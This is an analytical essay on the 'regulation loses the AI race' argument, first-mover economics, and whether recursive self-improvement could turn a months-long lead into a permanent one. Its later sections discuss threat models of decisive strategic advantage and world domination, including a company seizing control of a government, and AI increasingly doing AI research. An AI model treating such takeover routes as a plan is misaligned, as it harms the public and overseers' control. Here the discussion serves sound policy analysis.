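# First-mover advantage in AI, copying by followers, and the argument that regulation loses the race

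## The argument that regulation would lose the AI race

The race argument against regulating artificial intelligence (AI) is the claim that safety rules would slow whoever leads in AI, and that a rival would use the delay to take the lead and keep it. The rival can be another company, but in American politics it is nearly always China. The legal scholar Abiri (2025) writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the argument has spread through AI policy since 2022.

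The argument has already had some effect on American law. In January 2025 President Donald Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, whose safeguards he dismissed as "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the ban never became law. Supporters had warned that without it the United States would lose to China.

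### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A model loses this label when enough newer models are more capable.

Training produces a model by using software to adjust a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well or succeeds at the tasks its developer sets. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and a company with more chips can build better models and serve more customers.

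An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. According to a guide to Chinese AI by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, most of China's AI companies release their best models openly, while American companies mostly do not. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model a huge number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them, without seeing the stronger model's weights.

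A first-mover advantage is a benefit that a developer gets from being first and that an equally good rival arriving later does not get. If a rival reaches the same capability six months later and then gains the same customers and military uses, the leader's only advantage from being first was six months of extra use.

### Who makes the argument

Vice President JD Vance gave an early version of this argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, when he said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes the line with approval. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, reported the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Vance's line is about the health of the industry and does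 not depend on competition with China. Senator Ted Cruz linked regulation to that competition in May, when he announced a Senate hearing and wrote that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) has the words "Winning the Race" above its title and opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House also described the country as the leader in data centres, computing hardware and models, and said it must turn that advantage into "an enduring global alliance".

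David Sacks, a technology investor who served as Trump's AI and crypto czar, has made this argument most often and most precisely. At Davos in January 2026, he called fear of AI a "self-inflicted injury" and worried that the US would overregulate in a "fit of pessimism", according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). By June he had left the post, and he said in an interview that the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

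House Speaker Mike Johnson told business leaders in March 2026 that Congress would "regulate only where we must" and that America's chance to lead would not last indefinitely (Office of the Speaker of the House, 2026). On 13 September 2026, an interviewer pressed him on calls for a slowdown from the heads of leading AI companies, and he answered, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Trump said the same day that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump also said "we can put guardrails", without saying which, and that Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures".

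Companies make the argument too. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI warned that state AI laws could weaken American competitiveness and national security, and Google asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. The argument also has support in both parties. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has said that if America falls behind China on AI "we will fall behind everywhere". But Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) found legislators using the same stakes to defend very different policies. The public seems less persuaded by the argument. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of September 2026, which Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?* summarises, 55 percent of Americans supported slowing AI development, and respondents put safe development well ahead of global competitiveness.

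The argument has a Chinese counterpart. President Xi Jinping told a Politburo session in 2018 that China should occupy the high ground in critical AI technologies. In July 2023, Beijing issued rules for generative AI that dropped the blanket licensing proposed in an earlier draft but kept mandatory security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri thinks Beijing dropped the licensing to avoid slowing AI development, but he acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial because outsiders cannot see how Beijing deliberates.

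### The three premises

Abiri, who opposes the argument, identifies three premises that must all hold for it to work. He words its conclusion harshly, as the claim that every month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk reduction oversight could bring. Few of the politicians above have said anything so absolute. The argument's defenders could accept the following version.

1. Durable lead. Speed gained now produces a gap that rivals cannot quickly close, or at least one that lasts through the period when it matters most.
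2. Meaningful delay. Rules such as licensing, compulsory testing and disclosure cost a developer enough time to change who is ahead.
3. Net security benefit. The country that reaches the frontier first gains more security than it loses through fast and lightly governed deployment.

From these it follows that the leading country should postpone or dilute its rules until its lead is safe.

Defenders of the durable-lead premise can point to the cost of data centres, American controls on exports of advanced chips, and the trouble customers would have in moving away from models already built into their software. But Sacks's own estimate of the lead, six to nine months, is awkward for them. Sacks concludes that not one month should be wasted, while Abiri concludes that so short a lead is not worth sacrificing much for. Which of them is right depends on whether the leader can do something in those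 months that a later arrival cannot undo. Abiri concedes that giving up oversight might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure, set the dominant standards or make a breakthrough in defence.

The premise also has a defensive form, in which the aim is to avoid being second. Vance made this case when he warned that a pause might leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (People's Republic of China). This form assumes less than a promise of permanent dominance does. But if American leads vanish within months because knowledge leaks, a Chinese lead should vanish too, unless copying is easier in one direction than in the other.

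Abiri calls the delay premise the "low drag assumption", a confusing name because the premise is that rules cause a great deal of drag. Its defenders say that compliance takes money from research, that official review takes months in a field where months matter, and that researchers and investors will leave for countries with fewer rules. Only the difference in delay between the two sides affects the race. Sacks recognized this in January 2025, when he complained on X that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same, and added that it obviously would not. But China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023. An American rule that delays American developers by a month changes the gap by less than a month if Chinese regulators also delay theirs.

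Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the plainest official statement of the security premise when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote him in *The AI Race Isn't Real* as an example of what they oppose. The serious case for his view is that an authoritarian government with the best military AI could coerce everyone else, and that no domestic safety rule would protect Americans from that. But someone can see China as a serious rival and still reject the premise for the most powerful systems. Beall (2025) told a House committee that America should out-compete China commercially and militarily, but also that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted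 a narrow dialogue with Beijing and perhaps a verifiable deal.

The race argument fails if any one of its three premises is false. Other objections to AI rules, such as that they burden small firms or restrict speech, would be unaffected because they do not depend on competition with China.

Another complaint is that proponents of the argument are inconsistent. 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks, while in office, pushed to loosen restrictions on foreign sales by the chip designer Nvidia, although chips are one of the main things China lacks. Nvidia's chief executive defends such sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The complaint is fair and gives a reason to look at the proponents' interests, but it does not make any of the argument's premises false.

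### Whether there is a race at all

Some critics object to describing AI competition as a race. Arbel and Tokson write that a race has a finish line and AI competition has none. The space race had the goal of reaching the Moon, whereas AI capabilities keep accumulating and spreading to whoever can build them. They argue that the United States could not "win" in any lasting sense without conquering or permanently disabling China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh attacks the rhetoric of the race in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, and in a passage that Abiri cites he calls China's 2023 rules "quite heavy-handed", which fits badly with the picture of a rival running without restraint. A natural reply is that governments can be rivals without a finish line. In June 2026, two congressmen who want tighter chip controls spoke of an "indefinite race" (Office of Senator Banks, *U.S. In 'Indefinite'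 AI Race With China, Congressmen Say*, 2026). A government that fears falling behind will spend and legislate accordingly, and Arbel and Tokson accept that this fear can create the contest it describes, because each side sees the other's investment as a threat. Their objection seriously weakens the case for winning first and regulating afterwards, since a race without a finish line is never won, but it does much less to answer the worry about being behind at any given moment.

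### Companies and countries

The race between AI companies is different from the race between the United States and China, and treating them as one causes much confusion. Suppose Congress required every frontier developer in the United States to hold each new model for three months of testing. OpenAI would lose no ground to Google or Anthropic, because all of them would wait equally long. A company that fears being the only careful one might even welcome such a law. Chinese developers outside the law's reach would not have to wait, though, and they might gain on the Americans, depending on how far behind they were and how much they rely on copying American models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for pacing AI development, but he thinks companies in democratic countries can slow down together only within the lead they hold over China, according to *AI slow down*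 (Kumari, 2026).

Evidence about how long companies keep a lead doesn't fully apply to countries either. Arbel and Tokson observe that the leading laboratories change places on the leaderboards monthly. This shows that a company's hold on first place is weak, but it reveals little about the gap between countries, because when one American company overtakes another, the United States is still ahead.

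### Disclosure, delay and limits

"Regulation" covers measures that would affect a developer's speed very differently. Disclosure and audit rules require a company to report what it is building, publish its safety tests, or let outsiders check them. Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies is an example. The company keeps training while it complies, so the premise that regulation causes delay holds only if the paperwork or inspections take months of work.

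A release delay holds back a finished model for testing while development continues. Sacks was objecting to this when he warned against "an FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it in the United States. China already has something similar, a security assessment that delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by roughly six months. Such a rule costs a company sales, but it doesn't necessarily set back the country's AI capability to the same extent, because the developer can train its next model during the wait.

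Limits on compute or automated AI research are meant to slow frontier AI development directly. A government might cap the computing power used in a training run, or stop data centre construction, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in December 2025. It might also restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Kumari lists a speed limit on this among the international agreements that Amodei thinks possible. Because these limits are intended to cause delay, opponents don't need to prove that they would. The dispute is about whether the lost time would matter and whether rivals would accept the same limits.

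Politicians seldom say which of these they mean. Johnson's remark about China overlapping the United States was a reply to talk of a moratorium on development, and by itself it is not an objection to audits. His opponents and allies also use "moratorium" for opposite things, since the one some Republicans wanted in 2025 was a halt to state regulation.

Opponents of even light rules argue that small duties add up. Thierer, a policy analyst who testified to the House in 2025, described American developers as squeezed between European regulation and "excessive state and local mandates", to the benefit of China. A company that must comply with laws from dozens of legislatures could lose time even if each law required little. But this is mainly a complaint about the number of rulebooks, and Sacks himself told Fox Business that he would prefer one federal rulebook to a patchwork of state laws.

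## What being first earns an AI company

Business scholars have studied other industries for about forty years to learn whether being first wins a company anything it can keep, such as loyal customers or a supply of chips. When they began, the usual advice to companies was to be first, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*.

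### How a pioneer can gain

Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, reviewed the research of the time and found three main sources of advantage.

A pioneer may gain a technological lead. It starts learning earlier, so its costs fall sooner than its rivals' do, and it may win patents. AI companies have relied more and more on secrecy. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, point out that OpenAI withheld the size and design of GPT-4, its best model at the time, citing competition as one reason.

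A pioneering AI company may also take control of scarce inputs, including chips, data and experienced researchers, before its rivals can. A newcomer has to hire some of its staff from the market leaders, and Vipra and Korinek assume that people seldom leave a leader for a laggard without a large pay rise. But Lieberman, writing about first movers in general in his encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010), thinks that acquiring resources early is appealing in theory but seldom gives a large advantage in practice.

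Finally, customers may find it hard to switch suppliers. A business that has trained its staff on one supplier's AI and written its own software around it would have to redo much of that work to use another. A later rival with an equally good product must then offer something extra, such as a lower price.

Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product such as a messaging service more valuable to each user as more people use it. Vipra and Korinek thought in 2023 that network effects were fairly minor for AI models. Developers can use conversations with users for further training, but a chatbot does not become much more useful to one person because a colleague uses it too.

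In their handbook chapter *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), Lieberman and Montgomery advise suspicion of any claim of first-mover advantage that doesn't name a mechanism that could produce it. They also ask whether the firm was first in the technology, the product or the development of the market. In AI, who counts as the pioneer depends on which of these is meant. Google was first in the technology, since its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But OpenAI was the first to commercialise models built on it, which made Google a follower in the market.

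### What latecomers gain

Followers can free-ride on research that the pioneer paid for. This knowledge, which economists call a spillover, spreads when employees change jobs, when researchers publish, and when engineers take a product apart to see how it works. AI followers can also learn from a leader by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of the leader's model.

In studies from 1981 that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost, and that they had duplicated 60 percent of them within four years. GPT-4, by one estimate, cost over $100 million to train. If a follower could match a $100 million model for $65 million, the head start would have to earn the pioneer an extra $35 million to make going first worthwhile. If the follower needed only six months,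 the pioneer would have six months to earn most of that money. Mansfield studied patented products of an earlier era, so the ratio for AI could be quite different, but a company would still have to compare what the head start earns with what a follower saves.

Followers also benefit when somebody else finds out what customers want. OpenAI took the risk that few people would want a general-purpose chatbot. Once ChatGPT succeeded, Google and others could invest in rival products without taking that risk.

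A change of technology can help newcomers enter a market, particularly if the pioneer has invested too much in the old technology to move quickly. For example, Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer and failed when personal computers arrived.

It is hard to tell whether pioneers usually gain more than followers, partly because failed pioneers drop out of the data. Golder and Tellis (1993) traced the history of 36 product categories and found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed, against 8 percent of early market leaders. Lieberman and Montgomery object to some of their classifications. For example, Golder and Tellis treated Xerox as a late entrant to copying, but it could equally count as the pioneer of plain-paper copying.

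Pioneers do better than followers in studies of market share. Among American money market funds, which are easy to imitate, the first mover averaged 29.2 percent of its market, the second 19.2 percent and the third 5.7 percent. But Boulding and Christen (2003) found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for only the first 12 to 14 years, and less profitable after that. No company has been selling large language models for 12 years, so today's AI companies could still benefit substantially from being first. However, Agarwal and Gort (2001) found that rivals had become faster to enter new markets, with the average wait falling from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

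Whether studies find a first-mover advantage can depend on how they measure it. VanderWerf and Mahon (1997) found support for an advantage in 54 of 66 published tests. When they excluded tests that used market share or some other study designs they distrusted, they found no evidence of one. Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though he accepts that being first is better in some circumstances.

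It is also hard to tell how much a single company such as OpenAI gained from being first. Able firms may be more likely to go first, and they would probably have done well anyway. OpenAI's early success with ChatGPT could reflect timing, skill or luck, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Google had moved first in 2022.

### Fast technology and fast markets

To explain these mixed results, Suarez and Lanzolla (2007) argued in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* that whether a pioneer keeps its advantage depends on how fast the technology changes and how fast the market grows. Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez (2013) restated the claim in *Entry Timing Strategies*, arguing that smooth change in technology and markets helps early entrants and fast change in either harms them.

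Fast technical change hurts a pioneer because experience with the last generation of a product loses its value, while a newcomer can start with the best current methods. Market growth can reduce a pioneer's share even if switching costs keep all its customers from leaving, because most customers may not yet have chosen a supplier when the pioneer was the only one. If a company starts with every customer in a market that doubles each year, and all the new customers choose other suppliers, it will have half the market after one year and a quarter after two.

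*The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) tested the theory on 65 mobile phone companies in 19 European markets between 1998 and 2008. The industry suited the test because it was clear which company had entered each country first, and because the technology changed abruptly when operators moved from second- to third-generation networks. That change reduced first movers' market share and profits. Market growth, which averaged over 30 percent a year, also reduced their share, but the evidence that it reduced their profits was weaker.

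Vipra and Korinek applied Suarez and Lanzolla's scheme to AI in September 2023. They expected the market to grow fast because one model can serve many industries. The pace of technical change was harder to classify. Language models had improved greatly over a decade, but Vipra and Korinek thought the improvement had come in bursts, and that some of the apparent recent progress might be better packaging of existing technology. So they put AI among industries with fairly slow technical change and rapid market growth. A first mover in such an industry keeps its advantage only if it spends heavily on products, marketing and distribution, and makes the next jump in capability itself.

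Their judgement of the technology now looks wrong, or at least out of date. Developers replace their best models several times a year and, as Arbel and Tokson observed, seldom hold first place for long. AI therefore seems to belong with the industries where technology and markets both move fast and pioneers have the least protection. Vipra and Korinek did expect rapid, sustained technical change if AI models began to improve themselves, with durable advantages going only to incumbents that invested even more upfront.

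Lieberman and Montgomery think a pioneer is easiest to overtake when buyers agree about what makes one product better than another, because a rival then only has to offer more of that quality. Buyers of AI differ over price, speed and style, but most would prefer a more capable model to a less capable one. A soft drink company with the second most popular recipe is safer than an AI company with the second most capable model, because many people will still prefer its recipe.

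Samsung, however, is a good counterexample from the chip industry. It was repeatedly first to sell new generations of computer memory. At the start of each generation it had few competitors and could charge high prices, and it spent the profits on being first with the next one. An AI company might similarly use the income from a few months in the lead to pay for its next training run. Its advantage would then last for years even though each model's lead was brief. But Samsung had to win again in every generation, and it did so with strong technical skills built up with outside money. A study of hard-disk makers likewise found that early entry helped only the technologically strong pioneers.

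A rule that made a company miss one turn in the lead could therefore set it back by more than the length of the delay. The extra setback would depend on whether the company was funding its research from current profits. A company with patient investors could miss a turn and still afford the next training run.

### Who collects the profit

In *Profiting from technological innovation*, Teece (1986) asked why innovators often earn little from their inventions while imitators and customers do well. He concluded that when imitation is easy, the profit may go to whoever owns the complementary assets. These are the other things a company needs to sell an innovation, such as factories, sales staff and repair services.

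His framework begins with appropriability, meaning how well an innovator can capture the profits from its invention. According to *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, this depends mainly on the nature of the technology and on how well the law protects it. If a company can keep its invention to itself, it has time to buy or build whatever else it needs. Otherwise, it must compete with firms that already have those things. For example, Klepper and Simons (2000) found that radio makers survived longer in the new American television industry than firms without that background, and that the larger and more experienced radio makers dominated the industry throughout its history.

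Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) applied these ideas to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models*. They asked whether AI firms can control the knowledge they produce, and whether a newcomer needs infrastructure or skills that established companies can withhold. They expect a concentrated market. According to the summary in MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace*, a few key players would control it through their hold on specialised infrastructure and capabilities. The market could therefore stay concentrated even if no company kept its models ahead of the others.

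Computing power is the clearest complementary asset. Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer to train and run OpenAI's models. Vipra and Korinek thought in 2023 that costs this high would not deter newcomers for long at the existing level of capability, but they expected the real barrier to arise for larger and more capable models. Economies of scale are also large. If a model costs $100 million to train, a company with one million customers must recover $100 from each, while one with ten million must recover only $10. This favours the biggest company, which need not be the first. The developer also may not own the chips, as when OpenAI used Microsoft's, and a chip owner can rent its machines to whichever developer is ahead.

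**Distribution.** Google and Microsoft have built AI models into products that people already use, so they do not have to persuade those people to visit a new website or sign up with a new supplier. This is why Lieberman advises giant companies to be fast followers, which let a smaller firm pay to create the market and then enter quickly. He thinks a start-up's only good option is to pioneer a market or a niche within one. Early entrants often sell to larger companies, and AI followed a milder version of this pattern. By mid-2023 Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested in Anthropic, so both giants stood to profit if the younger companies succeeded.

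Being first gives a company more user conversations to learn from, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it may use ChatGPT conversations to improve its models. But the large technology companies had collected searches, emails, videos and documents for years before ChatGPT existed, which may offset the pioneer's advantage. Some of the most valuable data also stays with customers. A hospital that adapts a model to its own treatment records could in principle supply the same records to a rival developer later.

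**Enterprise contracts.** An AI company has a better chance of turning an early start into a lasting position with large customers than with casual chatbot users, who have put little effort into adopting any one product. A bank that has connected an AI system to its internal records, checked its security and changed how its staff work would lose some of the value of that effort if it switched suppliers. The bank might still make switching easier by using several suppliers or writing software that works with any of them.

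In three of these four cases, the advantage goes mainly to companies that were large before the AI boom. Google would still have its users and computing power if it had released its chatbot six months later. Speed helps a company more when it has to build these assets from nothing, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. This is one reason AI companies may honestly disagree about how much a delay would hurt them.

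### The "no moat" memo

In May 2023 a memo by a senior Google engineer leaked under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is a barrier that keeps competitors out. The engineer claimed that neither company had a significant one, and that success would depend on "owning the open-source ecosystem", meaning the community of outside programmers who build on freely available models. The memo was the engineer's opinion, not company policy, but it became central to the debate over whether anyone could dominate AI.

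The memo was partly right. Vipra and Korinek disputed it a few months later, but only for the most advanced models, where they saw substantial barriers in computing power, talent and secrecy. They agreed that competition behind the frontier was intense, and they listed many free models, some trained on the outputs of closed ones. Open models have since become a large part of the industry, and they now account for about a third of the world's AI work, according to Mozilla figures reported in Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path*.

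The same figures are evidence against the memo as a forecast of who would make money. Open models collect only about four percent of the money. If open models do a third of the work, closed models earn roughly twelve times as much for the same amount of work. Customers probably wouldn't pay that much more if they thought a free model was just as good for every purpose and just as easy to use.

Mozilla has an interest in these numbers because it campaigns for open software, though it has no obvious reason to make open models' share of revenue look this small. Closed models may also do harder work that costs more to provide. And a company that runs an open model on its own machines may pay nobody for the model, so the four percent leaves out the value that company receives. The figures show that closed developers still attract most of the spending, but not that they make a profit or that their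 customers could not leave.

The engineer's advice to own the open-source ecosystem resembles a later suggestion by Azoulay and colleagues that the best hope for a lively open-source sector may be a "rogue" technology giant that gives models away to hurt its rivals. Meta had some reason to play this role in 2023. Vipra and Korinek noted that, not being the first mover, it had chosen to release its models freely and try to become the leader among outside developers. As a follower, Meta was using openness to reduce the value of a rival's lead.

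### When rivals can match the model

If several companies have equally capable models, each can win customers by undercutting the others, until the price falls close to the cost of running the model. The money spent on training is then hard to recover. *Up the Stack*, a 2026 analysis of the AI industry, calls this the commodity trap and argues that developers can escape it. Most investment so far has gone into chips, data centres and models, but the analysis argues that lasting profit is most likely to come from products built on top of the models, systems embedded in large businesses, and switching costs that developers create on purpose.

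This is in slight tension with Azoulay and colleagues' heavy emphasis on infrastructure. The two views are compatible if infrastructure keeps small companies out without protecting the large ones from each other. Google, Microsoft and a few others can all afford enormous data centres, so having one gives none of them much advantage over the rest.

The commercial advantage that remains after rivals copy a model's abilities is therefore mostly that existing customers are reluctant to switch. They have built the supplier's product into their software, and the people who approved the purchase trust the supplier. Being first helps a developer gain this advantage, but only with customers who make long commitments while it is ahead. A three-month delay would seriously harm a company if many large businesses were choosing a supplier for the next five years in that quarter. It would do much less harm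 if most were still experimenting, or were signing short contracts because they expected a better model soon.

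## Whether a lead of months could become permanent

Customers' reluctance to switch can protect a company's sales, but it cannot make a short technical lead permanent. Followers usually catch up, but some researchers think AI could be an exception because AI can do AI research. Unlike a better jet engine, a better AI model can help develop its successor by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas. If this help is large enough, the developer with the best model will also improve its models fastest, and a rival a few months behind may never catch up.

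In the extreme case, recursive self-improvement would need no human help. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that "we are not there yet". But research could speed up greatly while people are still involved. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

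### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He says a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He thought a project could gain this advantage if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks. The leading project might then complete that jump before its nearest rival had begun it, and could disable the other projects.

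Many people found such a sudden takeoff implausible. Kokotajlo (2019) summarised their view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* before answering it. They expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth across many projects that trade with and steal from each other. They thought rivals would always be only slightly weaker than the front-runner and that coalitions would form against it.

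Kokotajlo replied that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. For much of history, a 30-year lead in technology was probably too little to conquer the world, but after the Industrial Revolution it may have been enough. He inferred that the faster technology advances, the shorter the lead a conqueror needs. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. Companies already hold leads of that length, so one would only have to keep its lead for a few years.

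Kokotajlo later withdrew this argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks, and the time the follower needs to acquire them. When everyone discovers ideas ten times as fast, a leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. A leader that relied only on its own discoveries would keep its three-year lead. But if 90 percent of its new ideas came from public research, that lead would shrink dramatically, because the follower would get those ideas too.

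Kokotajlo still thought a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom he quotes, thinks a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo answers that a company might gain control of a government instead of fighting one.

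### The mathematics of a seven-month lead

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, which is within Sacks's estimate of America's lead over China, and the follower goes through the same stages seven months later. Let A be a developer's capability, measured on a scale where one model can be twice as capable as another.

Under steady exponential growth, capability rises by the same percentage every month, or dA/dt = gA, where g is the monthly growth rate. With a seven-month lead, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays at e^(7g). If capability doubles every seven months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower today and will still be twice as capable in ten years.

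Now suppose that better models speed up research, so that dA/dt = kA². The monthly growth rate is kA, so a developer with a model twice as capable improves at twice the percentage rate. The leader's capability is A = 1/(kT), where T is the number of months until the formula makes it infinite. No real capability can become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then. The follower would reach the same point seven months later, so its capability is 1/(k(T + 7)), and the ratio of leader to follower is (T + 7)/T.

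| Months until the leader's growth runs away | Leader's growth rate per month | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.7% | 1.1 |
| 14 | 7% | 1.5 |
| 7 | 14% | 2 |
| 1 | 100% | 8 |

The follower is seven months behind in every row. It could therefore look close for years and then fall far behind in capability within a few months, without making any mistake. If power depends on the gap in capability rather than the gap in time, this pattern revives part of Kokotajlo's original argument. In the discussion under his review, he accepted that a better model might link decisive advantage to the lead in ideas.

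*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for this kind of growth. It depends on an elasticity, the percentage rise in the rate of improvement when AI technology becomes one percent better. Growth is exponential when the elasticity is one, and progress accelerates without any extra researchers or chips when it is above one. For kA², the elasticity is two.

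An elasticity below one makes a head start matter less over time. If it were one half, capability would grow with the square of the time spent on development. A leader 14 months in would be four times as capable as a follower seven months in. When the leader reached month 70, it would be only 1.2 times as capable as the follower.

### What copying does to the gap

The model so far assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. With a spillover term added for copying, the follower's capability, B, grows at the rate dB/dt = kB² + s(A − B). Each month the follower gains from its own research and also copies a share, s, of the difference in capability between the two developers. It might do so by distillation, hiring the leader's staff or reading its papers.

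Copying helps the follower most when it is far behind, because there is more to copy. In this model, the ratio of leader to follower falls whenever s exceeds the monthly growth rate the follower would get from its own research. Early on, when research adds only a few percent a month, even modest copying lowers the ratio. Close to the runaway point, research adds so much each month that a fixed rate of copying cannot keep up, and the ratio rises again.

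Suppose the follower copies 10 percent of the difference in capability each month, starting when the leader has 14 months to go. When the leader has one month to go, it will be about 2.1 times as capable as the follower instead of 8 times, and about one month ahead instead of seven. The 10 percent is only an illustration, and the leader still pulls away in the final days, but copying leaves it much less time to use its advantage.

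The same calculations show how much a regulation could matter. Suppose a rule has cut the leader's lead from seven months to four by the time the leader is 14 months from the runaway point. Without copying, the rule reduces the leader's advantage one month before that point from 8 times to 5 times. With copying, it reduces the advantage from about 2.1 times to about 1.7 times. The rule makes less difference when followers would have copied most of the lead anyway.

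Both developers have had the same k so far, but a developer with more chips can run more experiments, which gives it a higher k. The follower then takes longer over each stage, and its delay grows in months as well. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) applies this argument to the United States and China, claiming that an advantage in compute leads to better algorithms and then to "a durable lead in AI itself". It says that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. This is advocacy by a company that competes with Chinese developers, but the reasoning fits the model because chip controls would lower China's k and blocking distillation would lower s.

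The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo now leads, also thinks chips will decide the contest, but it expected a smaller gap. It estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent. But in the group's scenario, China stays only three to six months behind through 2028, partly because it pools its chips in one national project while American chips are split among companies. The group also thinks algorithmic secrets leak too easily to give either country a large lead.

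### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, and much of it is about the company itself. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its model Claude performs. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

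Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, from the Greek news site Reporter.gr, adds that a version of Claude rated the work before people checked the ratings. Even if the ratings are right, they do not measure speed. If Claude finished the 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about a third faster.

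Anthropic's other figures have similar problems. The company reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but more code may not mean proportionally better models. Its staff have also estimated how much Claude speeds them up, but METR warns that such estimates are hard to calibrate.

METR, an outside organization, has since reviewed data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed its employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in November in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Greater use of AI in research and development could account for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?*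 (2026). METR takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it free access to their models, and its estimate relies on Anthropic's own data.

The speed-up is also quite uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. He adds that six weeks earlier, in the system card for its model Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Judging only by the public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise kept its old pace, but the unreleased models make that hard to believe.

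A doubling of pace does not show that growth will keep accelerating. If every developer moved to a doubled but steady exponential rate, a seven-month lead that had made the leader twice as capable as the follower would make it four times as capable, and the ratio would stay there. If only the leader sped up, after a year it would have done as much work as two years at the old pace would have produced, and the follower would need 19 months to reach that point instead of seven. Anthropic's American rivals seem to be speeding up too. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

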